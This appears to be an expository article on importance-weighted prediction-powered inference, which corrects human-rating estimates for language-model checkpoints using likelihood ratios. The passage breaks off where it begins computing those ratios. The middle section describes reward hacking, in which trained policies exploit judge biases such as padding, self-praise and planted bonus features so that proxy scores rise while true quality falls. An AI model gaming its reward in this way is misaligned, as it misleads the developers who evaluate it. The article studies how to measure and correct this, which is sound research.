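# Importance-weighted prediction-powered inference with likelihood ratios between language-model checkpoints

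## Estimating human ratings from automatic scores, and the error a changed model introduces

Importance-weighted prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for estimating how highly people would rate a language model's answers when most of the available ratings are of answers from an earlier version of the model. It combines two older techniques. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimates an average from many cheap automatic scores and corrects the estimate with a small number of human ratings. Importance weighting uses data from one source to estimate averages for another by counting some observations more heavily than others. The combination is useful mainly during training, when the model keeps changing after people have rated its answers.

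A language model responds to a prompt by generating tokens (words or pieces of words) one at a time, picking each at random according to probabilities that it computes. The same prompt can lead to many different responses, so one can treat the model as a probability distribution over responses, which reinforcement learning researchers call a policy. Training changes the policy in small steps, and developers periodically save copies of the model, called checkpoints. The method uses an earlier checkpoint, $\pi_0$, whose responses people have rated, and the current checkpoint, $\pi$, whose quality the developers want to know.

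The human rating of a response is called its gold label, $Y$. The method takes this rating as the quantity of interest without checking whether the raters were right. The cheap substitute is a proxy score, $f$, which comes from a reward model (a network trained to predict human preferences) or from a language model instructed to act as a judge. A proxy can score every response from every checkpoint, but human raters are too expensive for that. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that teams therefore usually collect the ratings in advance, and the set stays fixed while new responses keep arriving.

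The target is the mean gold label of the current checkpoint's responses,

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[Y(x,y)\big],$$

where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ a response to it. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, set up the problem for language models in this way, under the name that reinforcement learning gives it, off-policy evaluation. The prompts come from the same distribution whichever checkpoint answers them, so only the responses differ between $\pi_0$ and $\pi$.

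### The PPI estimate

Suppose for now that people have rated some of the current checkpoint's own responses. The average of those ratings is correct in expectation but noisy, because there are few of them. Averaging the proxy over a huge number of responses gives a very precise estimate of the mean proxy score, which may differ from the mean human rating. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) use the human ratings to estimate the proxy's average error, then correct the proxy average for it.

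The calculation has two parts. The current checkpoint first answers $N$ fresh prompts, and the proxy scores all $N$ responses; call their mean the proxy average. Next, the proxy also scores the $n$ responses that people have rated, which gives a residual, $Y - f$, for each one. A negative residual means that the proxy was too generous. Adding the mean residual to the proxy average gives the estimate:

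$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde x_j,\tilde y_j) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i - f(x_i,y_i)\big).$$

(Angelopoulos and colleagues define the error the other way round, as $f - Y$, and subtract it. The result is the same, and survey statisticians have long known it as the difference estimator.)

If both sets of responses come from the same policy, the expected value of the estimate is $\mathbb{E}[f] + \mathbb{E}[Y] - \mathbb{E}[f] = \mathbb{E}[Y]$, which is the target. This holds even if the proxy is inaccurate. A judge that scored responses at random would make the estimate noisier but not biased.

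How noisy depends on two variances, which simply add because the two averages use separate responses:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{Y-f}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}.$$

The usual 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this quantity, with sample variances in place of the true ones. Proxy scores are easy to collect, so $N$ can be large enough to make the second term negligible, and the width of the interval then depends almost entirely on how much the residuals vary. Human ratings alone would give a variance of $\sigma^2_Y/n$. If the residuals have a fifth of the variance of the ratings, 200 human ratings combined with proxy scores give about the same variance as 1,000 human ratings alone.

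### Tuning how much the proxy counts

A poor proxy can make things worse, since $Y - f$ may vary more than $Y$ does. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore added a factor $\lambda$ that controls the proxy's influence:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde x_j,\tilde y_j) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i,y_i)\right).$$

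At $\lambda = 0$ the proxy drops out and only the human ratings remain; $\lambda = 1$ is plain PPI. The bracket has mean zero when both sets of responses come from one policy, so any fixed $\lambda$ leaves the estimate unbiased. The value with the smallest variance is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y,f)}{(1+n/N)\operatorname{Var}(f)}.$$

This is the slope of a regression of ratings on proxy scores, shrunk slightly because $N$ is finite. In practice one estimates it from the data. With $\rho$ for the correlation between gold labels and proxy scores, the variance at $\lambda^*$ is

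$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\left(1 - \frac{N}{N+n}\,\rho^2\right).$$

When $N$ is much larger than $n$, the proxy saves a share of the human labels roughly equal to $\rho^2$. A correlation of 0.5 therefore saves only a quarter of the labels, and saving half takes a correlation of about 0.71. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) arrive at the same rule for comparisons between machine-translation systems in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*.

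Tuning $\lambda$ also adds error, because the covariance has to be estimated from the same few labels. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed data with $n$ labels, PPI++ beats human labels alone only if the correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, which is 0.14 with 50 labels and 0.24 with 20. The paper also shows that using the same labels both to set $\lambda$ and to compute the estimate tends to give intervals that are too narrow. A remedy is to split the labels in half, use each half to set $\lambda$ for the other, and average the two results, though this raises the threshold somewhat.

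### What changes when the labels are old

All of this assumed that the rated responses and the fresh ones come from the same policy. During training they usually don't. The proxy average covers responses from $\pi$, while the residuals belong to responses from $\pi_0$. The expected value of the estimate is then $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[Y-f]$. The target is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[Y-f]$. Subtracting one from the other leaves

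$$\text{bias} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[Y-f] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[Y-f],$$

the mean residual under the earlier checkpoint minus the mean residual under the current one. Xiang and colleagues state the absolute value of this as their Proposition 1. The sign is worth keeping, because a positive bias makes the current checkpoint look better than it is.

The bias does not depend on the number of labels, so collecting more ratings of old responses won't reduce it. It also does not depend on the proxy's overall accuracy. A judge that scores every response 0.2 too high has the same mean residual under both checkpoints, so the bias is zero. A judge with a smaller average error can still bias the estimate if that error differs between checkpoints.

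The mean residual can differ between the old and new answers even when the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose the judge passes 90% of correct answers and fails 70% of incorrect ones, as in the main simulations of Lee and colleagues. If a fraction $q$ of answers is correct, the mean residual is $0.4q - 0.3$. If three quarters of the rated answers were correct but only half of the new ones are, the bias is $0 - (-0.1) = 0.1$, and PPI estimates the new accuracy as 0.6 instead of 0.5. Lee and colleagues propose a different estimator that removes this bias by inverting the judge's two error rates. It assumes those rates stay constant, but training against the judge is likely to change them.

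Tuning $\lambda$ does not reliably remove the bias that a changed model introduces. For a general $\lambda$ the bias is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[Y-\lambda f] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[Y-\lambda f]$. At $\lambda=0$ the estimate is an average of the old checkpoint's ratings, so the bias is the difference in true quality between the two checkpoints. The formula for $\lambda^*$ minimises variance without accounting for bias, so it may move the estimate in either direction.

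Xiang and colleagues give an example in which PPI++, which tunes $\lambda$, did worse than plain PPI. They used human votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous models, and estimated GPT-4's win rate from labels on another policy's answers. With one of their two proxies, the mean absolute error was 0.086 for plain PPI and 0.301 for PPI++. On a different benchmark, RewardBench 2, the two methods had similar errors. A likely explanation is that a weakly correlated proxy pushed $\lambda$ toward zero, which left PPI++ with little more than the win rate in the old labels. The shift in these tests is between different models, and neighbouring checkpoints of one training run should be closer together.

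### An example with three kinds of answer

Suppose a model produces only plain, padded and wrong answers. Plain answers are short and mostly good. Padded answers contain the same material with added filler, which raters dislike, but it raises the proxy score. Between $\pi_0$ and $\pi$, training has turned half of the plain answers into padded ones.

| Kind of answer | Share under $\pi_0$ | Share under $\pi$ | Mean gold label | Proxy score | Mean residual |
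|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Padded | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The current checkpoint's true quality is $0.3\times0.7 + 0.6\times0.5 + 0.1\times0.1 = 0.52$, and its proxy average is $0.3\times0.7 + 0.6\times0.8 + 0.1\times0.2 = 0.71$. Under $\pi_0$ the mean residual is $0.3\times(-0.3) + 0.1\times(-0.1) = -0.10$, so PPI with the old labels gives $0.71 - 0.10 = 0.61$ on average. The correct adjustment is the mean residual under $\pi$, $-0.19$, so the estimate is biased upward by $0.09$.

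PPI has removed about half of the proxy's error, but the remaining error reverses the comparison with the earlier checkpoint. The model's true quality fell from 0.58 to 0.52, while a developer who compares the old ratings with the new PPI estimate sees an improvement from 0.58 to 0.61.

The confidence interval does not account for this bias. Suppose raters accept or reject each answer, so that a gold mean of 0.7 means they accept 70% of plain answers. With 400 old labels and 10,000 fresh responses, the standard error is about 0.024, and a nominal 95% interval around 0.61 runs from 0.56 to 0.66. Intervals built this way would contain the true value only about 4% of the time. With 100 old labels, they would contain it about 53% of the time, because adding labels narrows the interval without removing the bias.

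The tuned estimate averages $0.58 + 0.03\lambda$. With accept-or-reject ratings and a very large $N$, the variance-minimising $\lambda$ is about 0.78, which gives 0.60. Reaching 0.52 would require $\lambda = -2$, which a rule based only on variance would not choose here. The old labels include padded answers, whose residual is −0.3, but in the wrong proportion. The weights in importance-weighted PPI are meant to correct that proportion.

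### Why the bias tends to flatter

The direction of the error in the example is expected if the model also trains on the proxy. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus a bias term $B$ plus noise. In that notation, the mean residual is minus the mean of $B$, and the bias of PPI with old labels is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[B] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[B]$, the amount by which the judge's average overscoring has grown since people rated the responses.

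Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, whether the score comes from quality or from $B$. A simple model of training shows when $B$ grows. Let training multiply the probability of each response to a prompt by $e^{tf}$ and rescale, so that $t$ measures how hard the optimisation has pushed. Leaving the noise aside, the mean of $B$ for that prompt then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[B] = \operatorname{Cov}(B,f) = \operatorname{Var}(B) + \operatorname{Cov}(B,Y).$$

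The variance is never negative, so $B$ grows unless the judge overrates mainly bad answers. A constant error has no variance and no covariance, so it leaves $B$ unchanged. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point about a proxy that differs from the truth by a constant and therefore ranks every response correctly. The judge with fixed error rates from the earlier arithmetic overrates wrong answers and slightly underrates right ones, so its covariance is large and negative. As a model truly improves, that judge's $B$ shrinks, and PPI with old labels understates the improvement. The tendency of old labels to flatter a changed model therefore depends on the judge having faults that a policy can exploit.

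Judges generally have some biases. Wang and colleagues introduced biases deliberately by training a small model, Qwen3-4B, against a judge that gave a bonus for one arbitrary feature, such as certain words or self-praise. They tracked the score with and without the bonus. In six of eight settings, the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it fell or levelled off, starting between step 68 and step 478. This did not happen in the other two settings, perhaps because the rewarded behaviour was too rare for the model to come across it.

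Judges with nothing planted in them show the same drift. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained models on medical and science questions, with a judge checking each response against a rubric, a list of criteria for that question, and a panel of three stronger models as the reference. Among the criteria that each checkpoint newly satisfied according to a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the share that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% over medical training and from 63% to 75% over science training. With a stronger judge, the share in medicine stayed between 15% and 21% with no upward trend, which suggests that old labels stay useful longer when the judge is good.

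Even so, the strong judge did not prevent padding. The panel, with the rubric in hand, preferred the trained medical checkpoint to the original model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale the trained checkpoint had gained 1.07 in completeness and lost 2.91 in conciseness and 1.02 in overall quality. None of the panel's models had supplied the training reward, so switching to a different judge for evaluation is not much protection if the new judge applies the same criteria. (The reference in this study is a set of models, as it is in most work of this kind, and human raters might draw the line elsewhere.)

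Length bias is only one possible fault in a judge, and not every judge has it. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that three judge models favoured longer answers regardless of content, while Claude leaned slightly toward shorter ones and GPT-4o was close to neutral. Using a larger judge doesn't solve the problem of faulty scores either. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies against judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters that gave a score without reasoning first. Most of the policies eventually reached the maximum score from their own judge while their score from a stronger reference judge declined, and larger judges mostly just delayed the decline.

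The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces this pattern to 2023 work by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, who found that the gap between proxy and true reward widens predictably as optimisation gets stronger. For PPI, this means that a fixed set of labels gets steadily more misleading as training continues, even though each rating is still correct.

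## Reweighting the old labels by the likelihood ratio

Importance weighting corrects the mix of old labels by multiplying each residual by the sequence ratio,

$$W(x,y)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

which is the current checkpoint's probability of writing exactly that response, divided by the earlier checkpoint's. A response that the current checkpoint is twice as likely to write counts double, and one that it is half as likely to write counts half. Developers who kept both checkpoints can compute the two probabilities token by token. The estimate is then

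$$\hat\theta_{\text{IW}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde x_j,\tilde y_j) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_i\,\big(Y_i - f(x_i,y_i)\big),$$

where $W_i$ is the ratio for the $i$-th rated response. With every $W_i$ equal to 1, this is ordinary PPI. Xiang and colleagues write down the same formula for language models and call it the doubly robust estimator, a name that comes from reinforcement learning and statistics.

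### Why the estimate is unbiased

Let $r(x,y)$ be the mean residual of one particular response, averaged over the ratings that people might give it. For a fixed prompt, the expected weighted residual over the earlier checkpoint's responses is

$$\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\,r(x,y) \;=\; \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y).$$

The earlier checkpoint's probability cancels, leaving the mean residual over the current checkpoint's responses. Averaging over prompts gives $\mathbb{E}_\pi[Y-f]$. The proxy average has expectation $\mathbb{E}_\pi[f]$, so the two expectations add up to the target, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[Y]$. As in ordinary PPI, the proxy doesn't have to be accurate.

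In the example with plain, padded and wrong answers, suppose that training changed only how often the model writes each kind. Plain answers went from a share of 0.6 to 0.3, so their weight is 0.5. Padded answers went from 0.3 to 0.6 and have weight 2, and wrong answers have weight 1. The correction is

$$0.6\times0.5\times0 \;+\; 0.3\times2\times(-0.3) \;+\; 0.1\times1\times(-0.1) \;=\; -0.19,$$

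and $0.71 - 0.19 = 0.52$, the true quality. Unweighted PPI gave 0.61.

The proxy average needs no weights because the current checkpoint generated those responses. The proxy helps only because it can score fresh responses that nobody has rated. If we instead estimated $\mathbb{E}_\pi[f]$ by weighting the proxy scores of the old responses, the weighted proxy scores in the two parts of the estimate would cancel exactly and leave $\frac{1}{n}\sum W_iY_i$, the plain importance-sampling estimate, which doesn't use the proxy.

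Weighting the ratings alone is also unbiased, but it is usually noisier, because a weight of 10 then multiplies a rating instead of a residual, which is normally smaller. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, give this as the reason to prefer the combined estimator, and *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) concludes that it "virtually always improves" on weighting alone. The improvement can be small, though. With accept-or-reject ratings, the variance per label in the example falls only from 0.445 to 0.413, because the proxy is so inaccurate on the padded answers, which carry the largest weight.

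### The variance, and how much the proxy should count

The old and the fresh responses are separate samples, so the variances add as before:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_{\text{IW}})=\frac{1}{n}\operatorname{Var}_{\pi_0}\!\big(W(Y-f)\big)+\frac{1}{N}\operatorname{Var}_{\pi}(f).$$

In the example, with 400 old labels and 10,000 fresh responses, weighting raises the standard error from 0.024 to 0.032. A typical 95% interval runs from 0.46 to 0.58, which is a third wider than the unweighted interval but correctly centred. The 400 old labels give about as much precision as 233 ratings of the current checkpoint's own responses. The loss of precision is far greater on long responses.

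The factor $\lambda$ from PPI++ carries over. Let

$$\hat\theta_{\lambda}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n W_iY_i+\lambda\left(\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N f(\tilde x_j,\tilde y_j)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n W_i f(x_i,y_i)\right).$$

With the weights in place the bracket again has mean zero, so any fixed $\lambda$ leaves the estimate unbiased. Its variance is a quadratic in $\lambda$:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}_{\pi_0}(WY)}{n}-\frac{2\lambda\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_0}(WY,Wf)}{n}+\lambda^2\left(\frac{\operatorname{Var}_{\pi_0}(Wf)}{n}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}_{\pi}(f)}{N}\right).$$

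Setting the derivative to zero and multiplying through by $n$ gives the best value,

$$\lambda^*=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_0}(WY,\,Wf)}{\operatorname{Var}_{\pi_0}(Wf)+\frac{n}{N}\operatorname{Var}_{\pi}(f)}.$$

If the two checkpoints are identical, every weight is 1 and the formula for $\lambda^*$ is the PPI++ formula of Angelopoulos and colleagues. In the example, the covariance is 0.186 and the denominator is 0.343, so $\lambda^*$ is about 0.54. This lowers the standard error from 0.032 to 0.029. The estimate averages 0.52 at any $\lambda$.

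The closest published relative of this formula is in Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*. They estimate a quantity for the unlabelled population and weight each labelled observation by the odds that an observation like it has no label. By Bayes' rule those odds are proportional to the density ratio, which here is $W$. Their best factor is again a covariance of weighted terms over a variance. (The estimators are not identical, since theirs divides by the sum of the weights and averages predictions over both samples.)

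In practice, one estimates the covariance and variances from the sample. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shows, for unweighted data that come in groups, that the resulting $\hat\lambda$ converges to the best value and that in large samples the tuned estimate is at least as precise as one from the labels alone. In small samples, however, a few heavily weighted labels can determine $\hat\lambda$ because the terms in the covariance contain $W^2$, so the label-splitting that Mani and colleagues propose for ordinary PPI makes even more sense here.

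Weighting also makes a constant error in the proxy matter. A judge that scores everything 0.2 too high does no harm in ordinary PPI, but in the weighted version its error adds $-0.2\,W_i$ to each term, and $W_i$ varies. The estimate stays unbiased but becomes noisier, or occasionally less noisy if the offset happens to cancel some other error. In the example, lowering every proxy score by 0.19, so that the mean residual under $\pi$ is zero, cuts the standard error from 0.032 to 0.030 with $\lambda$ left at 1. Dividing by the sum of the weights has much the same effect. A more thorough fix is to recalibrate the proxy by replacing each score with the expected rating given that score. *Predictions as Surrogates* (Ji, Lei and Zrnic, 2026) develops this method for ordinary PPI.

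No proxy can reduce the first part of the variance below $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[W^2\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid x,y)]/n$, its value when $f$ equals the mean rating of every response. This floor remains because people disagree about the same response, and the weights magnify the disagreement. Jiang and Li make the corresponding point about random rewards. In the example, the floor is a standard error of 0.029, which the mediocre proxy with its tuned $\lambda$ already matches to three decimals, so a better judge would barely lower the standard error. Only more ratings would help.

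### What the proof takes for granted

The proof uses the same function $r(x,y)$ for both checkpoints, which assumes that people would give a response the same rating whichever checkpoint wrote it. In the terms of Angelopoulos and colleagues, the distribution of the label given the input is the same in both datasets. This assumption is almost certain to hold if raters see only the text, but it fails if they know which model they are rating, or if the guidelines or the raters have changed. If today's raters would score every response 0.05 lower than last spring's raters did, the estimate would be 0.05 too high as a forecast of today's ratings, because it describes what last spring's raters would have thought of the new responses. Reweighting can't correct this error because the weights depend only on the text. Developers can check for it cheaply by having current raters rescore a random sample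 of the old responses.

The rated responses also have to be a random sample of what $\pi_0$ wrote. Teams often break this rule on purpose, for instance by sending raters the responses the judge seems least certain about. If the team recorded how it chose, it can correct for the uneven sampling by dividing each rated response's residual by $\xi$, the probability that the response would be rated, provided $\xi$ depends only on things the team can observe. *Prediction-Powered Inference with Inverse Probability Weighting* (Datta and Polson, 2025) reports simulations in which estimated values of $\xi$ worked nearly as well as the true ones when the model for $\xi$ was correctly specified. For a language model, the combined weight would be $W/\xi$, and the team would divide the weighted sum of residuals by the number of responses that were eligible for rating. The correction fails when the chance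 of a label depends on the rating itself, as with thumbs-down clicks from annoyed users.

Because the outer average is over prompts, the full weight is the probability of the prompt and response together under the new conditions, divided by their probability under the old ones. The prompt's probability cancels only if the old and new prompts come from the same distribution. Developers can easily arrange this during training by drawing both sets of prompts from one pool. It is doubtful for logs from a deployed product, since people may ask harder questions once the model improves. The weight would then need another factor for the prompt, which developers cannot calculate because no model generated the users' prompts.

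Finally, $\pi_0$ cancels out of the weighted average only for responses it can produce, so it must be able to produce every response that $\pi$ can. Suppose the current checkpoint has learned to praise its own answers, which it does in 10% of responses and the earlier checkpoint never did. The proxy gives these responses 0.9 and raters give them 0.3. None of the old labeled responses contain such praise, so no reweighting of them can correct the proxy's inflated scores, and the estimate is $0.1\times0.6=0.06$ too high.

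A language model that samples from its full distribution gives every token some probability, so the condition strictly holds. But if the earlier checkpoint would have used the trick only once in a million responses, the estimate is unbiased only because, very rarely, one enormously weighted label makes up for all the datasets that have none. Zou and colleagues rule this out with a stronger assumption, that the chance of having a label stays a fixed distance away from both 0 and 1, which limits how large the weights can get.

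Even with a ceiling on the weights, the effective sample size can be small. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) benchmarks rules for choosing which customers or patients to treat, with every weight kept at or below 50. When the old policy ranked people by the same score as the new one, changing how random it was only moved the median effective sample size from 0.56 to 0.52 of the labels. When the old policy disagreed with the new one about whom to treat, the median fell to 0.19. For checkpoints, this suggests that a varied $\pi_0$ gives good overlap only if it varies in the direction that training later takes.

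### Labels that the proxy or the policy has already seen

The proof takes $W$ and $f$ out of the average over ratings, which assumes that both were fixed before the labels came in. A proxy $f$ that is a reward model fitted to these same labels violates this assumption. It will match them better than it matches new ones, so its residuals are too small and so is the correction. If it memorises the ratings, every residual is zero and the estimate is just the proxy average.

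*High-Dimensional Off-Policy Evaluation without Sample Splitting using an Onsager Correction* (2026) shows that, in a high-dimensional setting, even one step of gradient descent on the evaluation sample can make the estimate inconsistent, that is, it can settle on a wrong value even with unlimited data. The paper derives a correction term that allows the whole sample to be reused. The usual remedy is cross-fitting, which splits the labels into folds and computes each fold's residuals with a proxy trained on the other folds.

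The weights can also depend on the labels. Reinforcement learning from human feedback typically collects ratings of $\pi_0$'s responses, fits a reward model to them, and trains $\pi$ against the reward model. The most convenient labels for evaluating $\pi$ are then the ones that influenced its training. Some responses got high ratings partly because the rater happened to be generous. Training makes those responses more likely along with the good ones, so they receive larger weights, and the evaluation counts ratings that were too high by chance more heavily than ratings that were too low.

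An artificial case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose raters accept every response with probability one half, whatever it contains, so every checkpoint has a true quality of 0.5. The proxy scores everything 0.5. Each prompt has one rated response, and training makes that response 20% more likely if the rater accepted it and 20% less likely if not, with small adjustments to all the unrated responses. The accepted half now has weight 1.2 and residual 0.5, and the rejected half has weight 0.8 and residual −0.5. The mean weighted residual is

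$$\tfrac12\times1.2\times0.5-\tfrac12\times0.8\times0.5=0.1,$$

so the estimate is 0.6. Training has accomplished nothing, and the evaluation reports a clear improvement. More labels would not help if training treated each of them in the same way. The average weight is exactly 1, as it should be, so looking at the weights would not reveal the problem either.

Training on the rated responses can also bias the correction even if the ratings aren't used. Supervised fine-tuning on these responses raises the probability of all of them, and if their average weight rises to 1.2, a uniform correction will be 20% too large. This problem can at least be detected, because the average weight is above 1.

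*A Practical Guide of Off-Policy Evaluation for Bandit Problems* (2020) reports a serious bias of this kind from evaluating a policy on the data used to build it. The bias was smaller with 1,000 samples than with 100, but it may not shrink in the same way for language models, because a large network can keep memorising single examples as the data grow, whereas a simple classifier comes to depend less on each one.

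Cross-fitting the proxy does not solve this problem. In Li's benchmark, fitting the outcome model on separate folds while leaving the policy unchanged made the estimates more optimistic than they were without cross-fitting. Splitting the data before learning the policy, and scoring each policy on the fold it had not seen, reduced the bias by 58% to 92% across eight settings with known effects (seven of them built on the same patient data). However, that procedure measures the training method's average performance, whereas the developers want to evaluate one particular checkpoint. With language models, it would also require a separate training run for each fold.

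The practical remedy is to set aside some rated prompts before training starts and use them for neither the reward model nor the policy. Jiang and Li note that the proxy and the policy may share training data as long as the evaluation labels are independent of both, so the reward model that supplied the training signal can still serve as the proxy. Holding out whole prompts is safer than holding out single responses, because a model may answer prompts it has trained on better than new ones, and the residuals would then describe only familiar prompts.

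If a team estimates the quality of twenty checkpoints from the same held-out labels and keeps the best, that checkpoint wins partly because its importance weights happened to favour outputs whose ratings were high by chance. Its estimate is therefore biased upward. The final estimate needs labels that were not used to choose the checkpoint.

Previous rounds of rating may well have shaped $\pi_0$, but this does not bias the estimate, because $\pi_0$ was fixed by the time people rated its responses. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits* (2021) proves more generally that the estimate stays unbiased even if the data-collecting policy keeps changing in response to past data, provided that the reward model for each observation uses only earlier observations.

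### The estimator's older relatives

The first PPI paper already included the weighted estimator, as a corollary about covariate shift, where the inputs are distributed differently in the labelled and unlabelled data but the relation between input and label stays the same. For a language model, the input is the prompt together with the response. Angelopoulos and colleagues assumed a known ratio and tried the method on US census data, regressing income on age and sex. They drew the unlabelled sample with weight 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men. Weighted PPI needed 177 labels to detect the effect, while using the labels alone required 282. The ratio depended on a single binary variable, so this was a much easier test than one with a ratio over whole texts.

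Survey statisticians have used such weights since Horvitz and Thompson's work of 1952. If a survey includes person $k$ with probability $p_k$, dividing that person's answer by $p_k$ makes the estimated total unbiased, because people who are less likely to be included count for more when they are. Datta and Polson apply this to PPI by dividing each residual, instead of each answer, by the inclusion probability. The sequence ratio works the same way, with $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ as the chance of drawing a response and $\pi(y\mid x)$ as its share of the population of interest. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) traces the unweighted method to the same literature. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) describes a version with survey weights on both samples, which would suit a team whose fresh prompts also need weights.

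Reinforcement learning reached the formula by way of off-policy evaluation. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) introduced it for contextual bandits, problems in which a system sees a context, takes one action and receives a reward. A model that answers one prompt fits this description if the whole response counts as a single action. The bandit estimator for one observation is

$$\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)f(x,y)+W\,(Y-f(x,y)).$$

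The sum is easy to compute over ten possible actions but infeasible over all possible texts, so the language-model version replaces it with an average over fresh responses. Standard off-policy evaluation could not do that, since it assumes that nobody can run the new policy. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that language models differ because generating text is cheap and only the grading is expensive.

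"Doubly robust" refers to a situation where one has to estimate both the ratio and the reward. The estimate then converges to the truth if either of the two models is right. To see why, let $\hat W$ be an imperfect ratio. The bias is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[(\hat W-W)\,r(x,y)\big],$$

a product of the error in the weight and the error in the proxy, and it vanishes if either factor is zero everywhere. When developers can compute the ratio exactly, the first factor is zero and the estimate is unbiased with any proxy at all. The second layer of protection has nothing left to do, and the proxy's only job is to reduce variance. (Jiang and Li say as much about their own setting.)

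The protection becomes useful again when the weights are wrong, whether from numerical error or deliberate capping. A proxy that is nearly right about most responses then keeps the bias small. In Li's benchmark, replacing exact probabilities with estimated ones raised the failure rate of plain importance weighting from 6% of cases to between 37% and 63%, while the doubly robust estimate hardly changed.

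### Labels that compare two responses

Many human labels record only which of two responses a rater preferred. Suppose $\pi_0$ wrote both, independently, and developers want to know how often people would agree with a pairwise judge about two responses from $\pi$. The probability of drawing the pair was $\pi_0(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_0(y_2\mid x)$ and is now $\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi(y_2\mid x)$, so the weight is

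$$\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_0(y_2\mid x)}=W(x,y_1)\,W(x,y_2).$$

With the weights from the example, a pair of padded answers has weight 4, a pair of plain answers has weight 1/4, and a mixed pair has weight 1. If every prompt has the same mix of answers, the mean squared weight rises from 1.45 for single responses to 2.10 for pairs. The weight is also a product of two likelihood ratios when developers use old pairs to compare two later checkpoints. The numerator for $y_1$ then comes from one later checkpoint and the numerator for $y_2$ comes from the other.

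One ratio is enough if only one side of the comparison has changed. When the second response always comes from the same fixed opponent, its probability cancels. The win rate of $\pi$ over $\pi_0$ itself is another such case, which Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, work out. Let $Z$ be 1 if the rater preferred $y_1$ and 0 otherwise. Then

$$P(\pi\text{ beats }\pi_0)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[W(x,y_1)\,Z+W(x,y_2)\,(1-Z)\big].$$

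Each term reweights one response as though it came from $\pi$ and leaves the other as a sample from $\pi_0$. Adding a proxy $g$ for the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ makes the correction $\tfrac12\,(W(x,y_1)-W(x,y_2))\,(Z-g)$. A pair whose two responses have equal ratios therefore contributes nothing to the correction, however far $Z$ is from $g$.

When both responses in a pair must be reweighted to the new checkpoint, the pair's weight is the product of two likelihood ratios. The logarithms of the ratios add, so the weight behaves like that of a single response as long as the two combined. This is a good reason to phrase the question as a win rate over the old checkpoint where possible, because then only one response needs reweighting. The problem is worse for rankings of longer lists. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (2024) studies feedback on $K$ responses that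 all come from the logging policy. If the responses are independent draws, reweighting such a ranking to a new checkpoint would require a product of $K$ ratios.

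## Computing the ratio from token probabilities

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. With $y_t$ for the $t$-th of $T$ tokens and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it,

$$\log W(x,y)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_0(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big].$$

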